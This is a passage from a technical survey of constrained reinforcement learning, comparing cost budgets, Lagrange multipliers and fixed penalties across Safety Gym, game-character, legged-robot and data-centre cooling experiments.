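| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per episode in some environment, a violation of 0.026 would mean 2.6 steps over the budget. Runs below the budget count as zero and cannot offset runs above it, so small random overshoots alone can produce a figure of this size.

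The results show that a robot can do well at these tasks without being safe. Agents that pursued the reward alone went far over the budget, while the two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost, which contradicted the 2017 paper. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. The Safety Gym tests also left out a safety margin that CPO had in most of its original experiments, which added to the cost an estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state (Achiam, 2021, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

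The ranking depends on treating the budget as a limit. Under the paper's scoring rule, any agent that exceeds the budget is worse than any agent that meets it, so CPO ranks below PPO-Lagrangian even though it collects more than three times as much reward. Subtracting 0.8 for each unit of violation would instead put CPO first with a score of 0.31, followed by PPO-Lagrangian with 0.22 and PPO with 0.20.

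The experiment doesn't show whether a limit works better than a good penalty, because none of the five algorithms used a fixed penalty. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.24 also doesn't show how much return an agent must give up to be safe. The average was 0.35 for Point and 0.37 for Car but 0.0 for Doggo, which came close to the budget but achieved nothing. Plain PPO had taught Doggo to walk, so the robot could do the tasks, and a better constrained algorithm might have found a policy that was both safe and useful. With Point, switching from PPO-Lagrangian to TRPO-Lagrangian raised the return from 0.35 to 0.57. The paper reports that the settings were tuned by hand and warns readers not to take the results as the best that each algorithm can do.

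Three seeds is also a small sample. *CRAX* trained its algorithms with 20 seeds and found that the margin of error averaged about 40% of the mean score after three seeds and 22% after five. On two tasks the margin was narrower after three seeds than after 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar scores. Each figure in the table above averages 54 runs, so the large gaps are probably real, but results for single environments are less reliable.

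The training runs for Point and Car lasted 10 million steps. A run that kept exactly to the budgeted rate throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps, which would be acceptable only in simulation.

### Graded costs

*CRAX*, released in June 2026, keeps the budget of 25 but changes what many of the costs measure. In its Goal task, the cost of being inside a round hazard that the robot can drive through is proportional to

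max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius)

The cost is zero at a hazard's edge and highest at its centre, so clipping a hazard incurs less cost than driving through the middle. Safety Gym's default count is the same for both if they take the same number of steps. Touching a solid obstacle still has a fixed cost. In the Pathway task, a two-legged robot has to place its feet among hazards, and the cost grows with the square of the depth. A foot halfway to the centre incurs a quarter of the cost of a foot at the centre. Falling over has a separate cost.

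In Safety Gym, some contacts incur no cost by design. In the Push task, the robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, but the block it pushes can pass through hazards at no cost. A designer who wanted to protect the block would have to count its contacts too.

Because costs are graded, the same total can reflect different behaviour. With a weight of 1 in the formula above, a total of 25 could come from 25 steps at the centre of a hazard or from 100 steps a quarter of the way in. Episode lengths also vary, from 200 steps for a robot arm to 2,000 for several other tasks. If every unsafe step costs 1, a budget of 25 allows 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest. In two tasks, the budget does not constrain the agent at the easiest level, since plain PPO, which ignores costs, averaged 15.0 in Pathway and 20.2 in a task where a humanoid has to stay below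 a low ceiling.

Two recorded routes from the easiest Goal task show that policies with similar rewards can differ greatly in safety. PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. CRPO, a method that switches to reducing the cost whenever it is over budget, steered around most of them and reached 31. Averaged over many episodes, PPO earned a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4, while CRPO earned 33.2 at a cost of 24.8, which is 9% less reward and 75% less cost.

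At the next level, the safer policy also earned more reward. P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent is over budget, earned a reward of 64.1 at a cost of 23.4, while PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. The best policy without a cost limit earns at least as much reward as the best policy with one, so PPO must have failed to find a good policy. This level introduces solid obstacles, and a robot that learns to avoid them probably gets stuck less often. If so, the cost signal helped the robot learn the task, though *CRAX* does not test this explanation.

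The Safety Gym paper also tests PPO-Lagrangian with cost budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Costs followed the budget in every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it to 35 increased it, so the choice of budget matters most when the limit is already strict.

### When the cost counts the wrong things

All these figures rest on the assumption that the cost counts the right things. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that it may not. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, have long known that a reward can look correct and still produce bad behaviour. A cost function can have the same flaw, in which case an agent could stay within its budget and still be unsafe. Constraints would then have moved the alignment problem from the reward to the cost function without solving it.

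In the Level 1 Goal environment, a robot could hit the vase in every episode and still have a total cost of zero, because the designers deliberately left the vase out of the cost. The numbers would be exactly the same if they had forgotten to include it.

In reply, Ray and colleagues point out that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They conjecture that separating instructions about what to do from instructions about what not to do makes the safety rules easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks. This answers the charge that constraints compete with other alignment research, but the cost may still be wrong, whether people write it or a program learns it. That objection applies equally to penalties, which would also omit a vase that nobody thought of.

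Two years later, Achiam wrote that Safety Gym can test whether a learning method works but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude stand-ins for real ones. He called for standard procedures for hazard analysis, along with datasets and tests for each field of use. In his example, even the best constrained algorithm will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first collected correct medical information and worked out how to measure errors against it.

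### Learning the cost from comparisons

A study from March 2026 tests the idea that a program could learn the cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained a cost model on pairs of robot runs. For each pair, a label gave the safer run, and further labels marked whether each run was within the true budget. The model gives every run a score Ĉ, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The usual way to fit such scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that run 1 is the safer of two runs at

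1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

A model can rank runs correctly and still misjudge whether their average cost is within budget, because the average also depends on how far apart the costs are. Suppose the budget is 20 and three runs cost 10, 15 and 65. Their average is 30, so the policy is over budget. A model might score the runs −1, −0.5 and 1, where a positive score means over budget. It ranks and classifies every run correctly, but the average score is −0.17, which puts the policy within the learned limit. Robot tasks are prone to this error because one collision often leads to several more, making a few runs far worse than the rest.

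The error appeared in all three of the study's navigation tasks, which come from a successor to Safety Gym. With the standard model, the robot in the Goal task ended with a learned cost of 0.12, close to the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was 27 against a budget of 20. The true cost also exceeded the budget in Push (42 against 35) and Button (51 against 40). Measuring how accurately the model classified runs would not have revealed the error, since in Button the standard model was right 82% of the time, slightly more often than the corrected model that Li and colleagues propose.

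Their correction trains the model to score unsafe runs above a margin rather than just above zero. In the example, raising the third score from 1 to 2 brings the average to 0.17, so the policy is now correctly judged to be over the limit. With a margin of 1 at the start of training, the true costs fell to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5, all within budget. In Goal, a starting margin of 0.1 left the true cost at 27, while a margin of 2 reduced it to 16 but also lowered the return. The method adjusts the margin during training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share.

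A program, not a person, labelled these robot runs using the environment's own cost, so the experiment tests whether a model can recover a cost that somebody has already written. If that cost omitted vases, the learned cost would omit them too. Human labellers also make mistakes, and when Li and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels in the Goal task, their model's costs were no closer to the true ones than the standard model's.

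Li and colleagues set a different budget for each type of task: 5 for three running robots with a speed limit, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They explain that a single budget would be either too loose to have any effect on the easy tasks or too tight for any method to do the hard ones. To check, they gave every task a budget of 20. When PPO-Lagrangian was trained on the true cost, its return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 in Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 in Button. For the running robots, the budget quadrupled but returns rose by at most 7%.

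Achiam reports later Safety Gym experiments in which the limit also varies. It is 25 for Point in the Level 1 Goal environment, and in the Level 1 Button environment it is 50 for Car and 200 for Doggo. A limit of 200 allows a fifth of all steps to be unsafe. The rule against touching gremlins carries over from Car to Doggo, as Ray and colleagues argued such rules should, but the limit does not. Doggo may break the rule four times as often, presumably because it is harder to train and not because anyone thinks its collisions do less harm.

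## Video game characters whose energy, terrain and gaze were limited by rate

Cost signals can also describe behaviour that has little to do with safety. A game studio might train a computer-controlled character to reach a destination and then dislike how it gets there. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem with the game company Ubisoft in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method lets a designer state how often each unwanted behaviour may occur.

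### Requirements outside the reward

In the Arena environment, a character has to reach a green tile. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving, which ends the episode, and small rewards for getting closer. The designer also wants it to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and have energy left 99% of the time.

The reward has no term for energy, terrain or gaze. The character has separate controls for walking and turning, so it earns the same reward for the same path whether or not it faces the marker. Avoiding lava can require a detour. In OpenWorld, a second and much larger environment, the character also has to stop moving to recharge.

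The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unwanted event:

R′ = R − w₁·1[not looking] − w₂·1[in lava] − w₃·1[out of energy]

Each bracketed term is 1 at a step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Trying every combination took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three.

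With the gaze requirement alone, all seven agents looked at the marker often enough, and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of the 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. One had penalties of 0.1 and 2, and the other had 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents both met them and reliably reached the goal.

Good penalties may still exist. The search used a coarse grid of seven values per weight and trained each combination only once, so a good one could have failed by chance. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would help. They also did not train a constrained agent on the same three requirements for the same 3 million steps. Their main constrained experiment has five requirements and lasts 10 million steps. Still, the work grows quickly with each added requirement. The 343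 runs used about a billion steps in total, and a fourth requirement would have raised the number of runs to 2,401.

### Why an indicator makes the budget readable

A budget can be as hard to choose as a penalty. Roy and colleagues give the example of a 2020 study by Zhang and others, who had to train simulated robots without constraints to learn how large the costs usually were before they could pick sensible limits.

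Indicator costs avoid this step. Take the indicator for lava, and let P_t be the probability that the character is in lava at step t. The expected discounted cost is then

J_c(π) = P_0 + γP_1 + γ²P_2 + … + γ^T P_T

If the character were always in lava, every P_t would be 1 and the total would be

Z(γ, T) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T

No policy can have a cost higher than Z. Dividing J_c by Z gives a weighted average of the probabilities P_t, in which step t has weight γ^t/Z. This average is the probability that the character is in lava at a step drawn at random with those weights, which make early steps more likely. Dividing both sides of J_c ≤ d by Z therefore turns the budget into a rate, d/Z, between 0 and 1.

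The two environments show how much easier the rate is to interpret. The discount factor is 0.9 in Arena and 0.99 in OpenWorld, so in long episodes Z is about 10 and 100. A budget of d = 0.1 would allow lava at 1% of steps in Arena but only 0.1% in OpenWorld. These happen to be the rates that the researchers chose:

| Event | Limit in Arena | Limit in OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% | 10% |
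| Off the ground | 40% | 40% |
| In lava | 1% | 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy | 1% | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% | None |

Discounting still distorts the rate. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps of a long episode carry about 65% of the weight, so wading through lava near the end would barely affect the measured rate. Roy and colleagues therefore count every step equally when they check the limits. In Arena, they check the latest 2,000 steps, so a 1% limit allows 20 steps in lava. The networks that predict future costs for the policy still use a discount to keep training stable, so the policy does not learn from exactly the rate being checked.

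The designer still has to decide whether 1% is the right limit for lava, but anyone on the team can understand that figure and argue about it without knowing the discount factor or the scale of the reward.

### Bonuses, penalties and the end of an episode

Suppose the designer pays the character a bonus w for each step spent looking at the marker, instead of charging it w for each step spent looking away. These seem equivalent, but

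w·1[looking] = w − w·1[not looking]

so the bonus scheme pays an extra w at every step. As with the delivery robot's idle steps, such a constant matters only if episodes can differ in length, and in Arena the episode ends when the character reaches the goal.

If w = 0.05 and the character always faces the marker, then, ignoring discounting and the small rewards for progress, it earns 1 under the penalty scheme whether it reaches the goal in 20 steps or 100. Under the bonus scheme it earns 2 in 20 steps and 6 in 100, so it has an incentive to take longer. Penalties create the opposite incentive. A character that keeps losing 0.05 a step may look for any way to end the episode, such as jumping off a cliff if the game has one.

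Roy and colleagues take this warning from earlier work. They point out that indicators let a designer ask for the opposite behaviour without switching between penalties and bonuses. If I is 1 when the character looks at the marker, then 1 − I is 1 when it looks away. Capping 1 − I at 10% makes the character look at the marker at least 90% of the time, and capping I at 10% makes it look away that often. In both cases training penalizes the unwanted event and gives no bonus for staying in the episode. A character that is over a limit still benefits from finishing early, but in Arena the way to finish early is to reach the goal.

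### Meeting five limits without doing the task

Constrained agents could reach the goal while meeting any one of the five Arena limits. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five together, the agents met the limits but failed at the task. A character can satisfy all five by standing on safe ground, facing the marker and recharging. Later runs found policies that met the limits and also reached the goal, so standing still was feasible but not optimal, and the earlier failure came from the training.

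Part of the cause was a safeguard on the Lagrange multipliers, which rise for as long as the agent exceeds a limit. In one test, the researchers forbade a character ever to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew so large that learning broke down. To prevent this, they made the multipliers and the weight on the reward add up to 1:

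λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts z_k for each of the K limits, and the reward gets the remaining weight. If a_0 is 0, one limit with z_k = 2 leaves the reward a weight of 0.12, and five such limits leave it 0.03. The agent then has little incentive to seek the goal while it learns to obey the limits. Once it obeys them, it struggles to change its behaviour without breaking one.

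The remedy was to add a success constraint, which required the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Standing still now violated this constraint, and the agents learned to do the task while meeting the other five. They learned much faster when the reward's weight was the larger of its usual value and the success constraint's multiplier. This version, which the paper calls a bootstrap constraint, also strengthens the small rewards for progress, which guide the agent before its first success.

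In theory the success constraint is almost redundant. The delivery example with c = −r showed that a minimum on the return never changes the best feasible policy, and success in Arena is nearly the same as return. The constraint still helped in practice because it changed how training progressed.

The method also worked in OpenWorld, which has tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that launch the character into the air. The agent had four behavioural limits and a success target of 80%, and needed up to 50 million steps.

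A constraint on success can be more useful when the reward measures something else. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on school mathematics problems with a reward for short answers and a constraint on correctness. Their largest model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using an average of 257 tokens (word fragments). A method that combined the same scores without constraints produced answers half as long, but only 76.8% were correct. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by defining robot tasks entirely by constraints.

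### The case for a better penalty

In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) concedes that some behaviours may not be expressible as an indicator function, and that training takes longer because the multipliers have to adapt. He still recommends constraints as the default because, in his experience, they save several rounds of redesigning the reward.

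Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, see a deeper problem with indicators. An indicator for collisions gives no warning as a robot approaches an obstacle, so the robot must collide many times before it can predict collisions. They prefer a penalty that measures how dangerous the policy would be in similar situations.

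Their method starts from rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". When the robot enters a state covered by a rule, a program samples other states that the rule covers and calculates the share in which the policy would choose the forbidden action. The training reward falls by this share. With 100 samples, the estimate averaged 76.0% and took about 0.05 seconds, while exact verification gave 76.5% and took more than two and a half minutes.

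They tested the penalty on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates without a map. The robot can drive through obstacles, so a collision may save time. The table gives average results in an environment the robot had not seen during training. All four agents use PPO, the standard algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments.

| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 10.0 | 52.0 |
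| Fixed penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Penalty based on the rules | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Lagrange multiplier on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The agent with the rule-based penalty reached three times as many goals as the Lagrangian agent at about the same collision cost. This is good evidence for the richer measurement but weaker evidence against limits, because the Lagrangian agent had only the collision signal. A fixed-penalty agent with that same signal reached more goals than the Lagrangian agent but had more collisions. Marchesini and colleagues also had to take the Lagrangian agent's budget from the fixed-penalty agent's average cost, which is the kind of calibration that Roy and colleagues wanted to avoid.

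The rules need expert knowledge, and the robot often got into unsafe states that none of them covered. The method therefore automatically adds a rule after each unsafe event that forbids the same action in nearby states. On a simulated drone, these automatic rules alone gave a better balance of reward and cost than the Lagrange multiplier, which had difficulty keeping cost within the budget of 20.

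### Later comparisons of penalties and limits

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test that was fairer to fixed penalties. They trained agents on eight robot tasks with 25 fixed penalty weights and ten seeds per weight. For each task and each of two cost limits, they picked the weight that worked best and compared it with two methods that adjusted a multiplier during training. One method used the simple update, and the other also responded to the size of the current breach.

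The fixed weight gave the highest return within the limit in two of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the simple update in seven and the other update in six. All three exceeded the limit in the remaining combination. The fixed weight might have done better if the researchers had chosen it more precisely instead of reading it off a smoothed curve. In one task with a limit of 25, for example, the chosen weight produced a cost of only 4.75. But the search had already taken 250 runs per task, and the best weight varied with both the task and the limit.

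The curves also show that a limit's effect on return depends on where it is set. When a robot had to circle a point, tightening the limit below about 20 sharply reduced its return, while loosening it beyond 20 raised the return only a little. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method at several limits.

In *CRAX*, a fixed penalty kept the cost within budget in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian did so in seven, eight and eight tasks, but at the two harder levels it never earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within budget. Ordinary training settings also had a large effect on reward. In the Push task, limiting PPO to smaller policy changes per update raised the reward of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

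Girgis and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Arena experiments, found that a penalty's weight can also be a poor guide to its effect on training. Their algorithm scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, then divides by the spread of the scores. If the reward and costs are combined before this division, a cost that varies more between attempts has more influence than its weight alone would give it. In a small grid world with lava, a weight of 0.01 was enough to eliminate nearly all visits to the lava. When they rescaled the reward and each cost separately before combining them, increasing the weight reduced the visits gradually.

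They then used the corrected method to train a driving model, with a 99% target for staying on the drivable part of the road. Before training, the model met this requirement in 78.9% of real scenes. Training with fixed weights chosen to address its weaknesses, with 0.8 of the total weight on this requirement, lowered the figure to 76.5%. Training with limits raised it to 92.8%, still short of the target. The model's score for progress along the route was 0.80 with limits, compared with 0.89 with fixed weights.

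## Energy use and operating limits in walking robots and data-centre cooling

The game character in Arena had to have energy left at 99% of steps, so energy was a cost with a budget. In physical machines, energy is often a term in the reward instead, or the only quantity that a controller tries to reduce while everything else stays within limits. Designers choose which quantities to treat as costs, and a robot's motor torque can be both part of its reward and subject to a limit.

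### Energy at a fixed price

*Sim-to-Real* (2018) has the simplest arrangement. Its reward for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, is at each step

r = distance covered in the desired direction − 0.008 × energy used

where energy is motor torque times joint speed times duration. The researchers did not tune the weight of 0.008, because training worked over a wide range of weights. A fixed price is therefore not always hard to find. It helped that the reward had only two terms and that nobody had asked for a particular speed or power, so there was no target to miss.

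### Torque as an effort and as a limit

The requirements were stricter for Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. Working at KAIST, a South Korean university, they trained legged robots to follow speed commands over rough ground without seeing it. Rewards for such controllers often have ten or more terms, and engineers can spend months tuning them. Kim and colleagues kept three:

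- the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocities
- the sum of the squared joint torques
- a measure of how abruptly the target joint positions change

All three enter with a minus sign, so the highest possible reward is zero. An operations researcher would call the whole sum a cost.

The other requirements became 11 limits. Six use indicator costs to cap how often an event happens, and five limit the average of a physical quantity.

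| What the cost measures | Limit | Basis for the range or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque out of range | 2.5% | Range from the robot's description file |
| Joint speed out of range | 2.5% | Range from the robot's description file |
| Joint angle out of range | 2.5% | Engineers' choice of range |
| Contact by any part except the feet | 2.5% | Same for every robot |
| Body at the wrong height or too tilted | 2.5% | Range adjusted for the robot's size |
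| Feet out of step with the intended gait | 25% | Engineers' choice of gait |
| Body motion that nobody commanded | 0.35 | Logs from training |
| Speed of feet sliding on the ground | 0.2 m/s (0.5 for Atlas) | Logs from training |
| Peak height of each step | At least 5 to 15 cm | Robot's size |
| Height of the highest foot | At most 9 to 20 cm | Robot's size |
| Difference between left and right movements | 0.1 | Same for every robot |

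A description file is a standard document that lists a robot's parts, dimensions and motor limits. It gives each motor's maximum torque, but not the 2.5% limit. Kim and colleagues chose that figure because a limit of zero is very hard to meet when the policy and the terrain involve chance. The 2.5% is an average over joints, so a robot with 12 joints could meet it with one joint out of range at 30% of steps if the other 11 always stayed within range.

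Torque therefore appears in both the reward and the cost. The reward term uses the sum of squared torques, which Kim and colleagues treat as a stand-in for energy. The cost records whether any motor has left its permitted range. Suppose a robot has four motors, each with a limit of 8 newton-metres (Nm). Applying 5 Nm at every joint gives a sum of squares of 100, and so does applying 10 Nm at one joint and nothing at the others. The reward term is the same in both cases, but only the second breaks the limit. Applying 7 Nm at every joint nearly doubles the sum, to 196, without breaking the limit.

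The torque limit also carried over between robots better than the torque penalty in the reward. Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and Atlas, a two-legged robot 1.9 metres tall, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. The torque penalty was the only reward coefficient they had to retune. It ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah, in addition to an automatic correction for mass. The torque limit needed no tuning, since a program read each robot's torque range from its file and the 2.5% figure stayed the same.

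In simulation, all seven robots met all their limits. Torque was out of range at most 0.4% of the time, and joint speed at most 2.1%. The researchers then tested two of the robots outdoors. In 25 minutes of data from one, Raibo, joint angles were out of range 0.7% of the time, speeds 0.1% and torques 0.2%. Raibo's own sensors could directly measure only these three of the 11 costs. When the researchers doubled the penalty on torque in simulation, Raibo used less torque and still met every limit.

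They also compared their method with a 12-term reward they had tuned for Raibo. With the same settings, Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy, followed commands poorly under the 12-term reward but well under the three-term reward with limits. On Raibo, the 12-term reward gave more accurate tracking, with an average error of 0.36 against 0.50, but most of this gap closed when both methods used the same formula for the tracking term. The advantage of limits here was in moving to a new robot.

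In a smaller test, the researchers started with a robot that slipped, knocked its body and ignored the intended gait. They needed three training runs to fix all three faults with limits, and nine with penalties. The count depends on the starting guess for the penalty weights, however. The first penalty on body contact had a weight of 1, and the one that worked had a weight of 10,000.

One feature of their algorithm departs from the idea that a cost within budget should not matter. For each limit, training adds the term

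log(d − J_c) / t

to the objective, where t is a setting. The slope of this term acts as a price on the cost, equal to 1 / (t × unused budget). The price is small when there is plenty of slack and climbs steeply near the limit, but it is never zero. (If a policy starts over the limit, the algorithm temporarily raises d.) With t = 100 the robots stayed well inside most limits, and the gait cost, for example, was between 12% and 17% against a limit of 25%. With t = 10 Raibo kept a wider margin and followed commands less well. An alternative algorithm that ignored costs within budget used up several budgets completely, yet earned slightly less reward. Kim and colleagues think that the gentle pressure inside the limit guided training towards better movements, such as steps that slip less.

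### Minimum power at a given speed

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, reversed the roles of reward and cost. They set a minimum for the reward, which was walking speed, and sought to minimise the power a simulated Minitaur used.

To compare the two arrangements, let J_v be the expected speed and J_p the expected power. A designer can maximise speed with at most P watts, or minimise power at a speed of at least v. The Lagrangians are

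J_v − λ(J_p − P)

μ(J_v − v) − J_p

If λ = 1/μ, both expressions rank all policies in the same order. Both problems therefore involve the same trade-off between speed and power, and the designer chooses which one to fix. If the fastest walk on 143 watts is 0.55 metres per second, then 143 watts is also the least power for that speed, as long as extra power always allows some extra speed.

Bohez and colleagues compared their method with four fixed penalty weights on power. To help the fixed-weight runs, they gave no reward for speed above the target. A minimum on average speed would let the robot alternate between stalling and sprinting, so their method learned a multiplier that varied with the robot's state. The table shows the results for a target of 0.5 metres per second. The power figures include a penalty for legs that hit the body.

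| Training method | Average speed (m/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.003 | 0.00 | 61 |
| Price of 0.001 | 0.63 | 251 |
| Price of 0.0003 | 0.63 | 333 |
| Price of 0.0001 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Minimum speed with adjusted multipliers | 0.55 | 143 |

With the highest penalty on power, the robot saved power by standing still. With the other penalties, it walked faster than necessary, but the extra speed explains only part of the extra power. With a target of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.001, the robot walked at 0.46 metres per second on 196 watts, which is slower than in the last row of the table and uses more power. The adjusted multipliers had apparently led to a better way of walking. A penalty between 0.001 and 0.003 might have narrowed the gap. At a target of 0.1, the robot used less power with the best fixed penalty than with the constraint (104 watts against 127), though it fell marginally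 below the target.

When the researchers rewarded speed without a cap, the robot either stood still or ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second. None of the four penalty weights produced a speed in between. The same jump between extremes occurs in the two-state problem.

An agent that only has to meet a minimum reward has no incentive to exceed it. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to walk with an average reward of at least 0.9 per step while using little force. Over whole episodes, its reward was 0.87, compared with 0.96 under the benchmark's original reward, and its force penalty fell from 29.6 to 21.6. The robot saved effort by slowing down. A designer who wanted the fastest possible walk would instead limit the force and maximize the reward.

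*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats speed and energy efficiency as objectives, and falling as a cost with a limit. One policy learns many trade-offs between speed and efficiency, so the user can choose a trade-off after training instead of fixing it beforehand.

### Limits that do the reward's work

If a minimum speed can replace a reward for speed, limits can take over more of the task. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, tested this on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. Their method, short for "constraints as terminations", has no Lagrange multiplier. When the robot breaks a limit, training shrinks the reward for that step and for every later step by a fraction

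δ = the largest value of p_i × (breach of limit i / largest recent breach of limit i)

where p_i is a setting for each limit and the ratio cannot exceed 1. If p is 0.25 and the torque is over its limit by half the largest recent excess, the robot loses an eighth of its present and future reward. Because the loss is a share of the reward, the designer does not have to match a penalty to the reward's scale. But p is still a price that someone has to choose, and the formula contains no budget. How often the robot breaks a limit is a result of training and not an input to it.

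Torque here was limited to 3 Nm per joint, and the reward did not penalise effort. One version rewarded the robot for following speed commands, while another made following them to within 0.2 metres per second an additional constraint. The researchers tested both versions with a physical robot on stairs, a slope and a platform as high as its body.

| Role of speed | Obstacles crossed | Time over the torque limit |
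|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Limit | 90.6% | 1.7% |

With speed as a limit, the robot crossed more obstacles but broke the torque limit more than three times as often. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it was more likely to try unsafe movements to keep up its speed. The formula for δ may have contributed, because it counts only the largest loss. A robot that is already too slow can therefore also exceed the torque limit without increasing δ, as long as the torque loss is the smaller of the two.

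*Constraints as Rewards*, from researchers at Sony, trains Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up from an arbitrary pose. The reward is zero at every step, and five kinds of limit define the task. At the end, each hip and knee must be within 0.001 radians or metres of its target, and the body must be nearly level. The robot must not fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a hip faster than 2 radians per second. Lagrange multipliers set the weight of each requirement during training.

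The researchers first compared five handwritten rewards with a version that used only the pose and falling limits. Only that version made the robot stand up, though they do not claim that no reward could work. With all the limits in place, the physical robot stood up from all 19 starting poses. In simulation, the body touched the floor for 0.6% of the recorded time, although the limit was zero. With an adjusted multiplier, a limit of zero works much like a quantity to minimise.

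With a reward of zero, all policies that meet the limits count as equally good, including one that wastes energy. The Sony researchers accept that their approach suits some tasks badly, such as walking as fast as possible, and recommend combining limits with a reward for those tasks.

### Cooling as a set of limits

A controller that minimises only cooling energy does best by switching everything off. The requirement to keep the data centre cool therefore comes from the operating limits, just as the Minitaur's requirement to move came from its minimum speed.

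*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests that DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, ran at two sites. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, chillers cooled water that then cooled the air in the buildings, and cooling towers released the heat outside. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step.

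The limits came from discussions with Trane and the managers of the buildings. There were 59 on the controller's actions, such as the lowest temperature setting for a chiller, and 24 on sensor readings. The managers could easily look at a situation and recognise that something was wrong, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. They also found it very hard to put a penalty value on a breach, which is one reason why Luo and colleagues used limits. Every five minutes, their system worked as follows:

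1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest reading of each sensor that had a limit.
3. The system discarded any combination whose average prediction, plus one standard deviation across the networks, broke a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a charge for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried another promising one in order to learn.

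If the water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C), a combination with a predicted maximum of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7°F. One with a predicted maximum of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.6°F fails, because the sum is 45.2°F.

This procedure keeps the measurement separate from the limit until a decision is made. The networks predict a temperature rather than a penalty, so their predictions still apply if a manager moves the limit to 46°F. A network trained to predict the total of energy and penalties would need retraining.

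The system could guarantee that it would meet the limits on actions but not those on sensor readings, which depended on the weather and the accuracy of the predictions. The building's own control software therefore checked each action and could change it. If the system broke a limit by more than a tolerance, or found no permitted action, the plant returned to its usual rule-based controller. People at DeepMind and Trane could also switch the system off.

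Each test lasted three months, and the new system and the rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new system used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the saving over an average plant might be larger. Both controllers stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, and about equally often.

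Some of the first limits were too strict. Sometimes they contradicted each other and left no permitted action. In other cases, the rule-based controller did things that the new system was not allowed to do, so the team relaxed the limits. Those changes brought the written limits into line with how the plant already ran, although they could look like loosening safety to save energy.

Enforcing even a sound limit requires an accurate sensor. At one site, the limit of 45°F applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, while the chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher. The system learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. But if that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is actually at 47°F and the plant is over its limit with no breach recorded.

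### Data centres from 2018 to 2026

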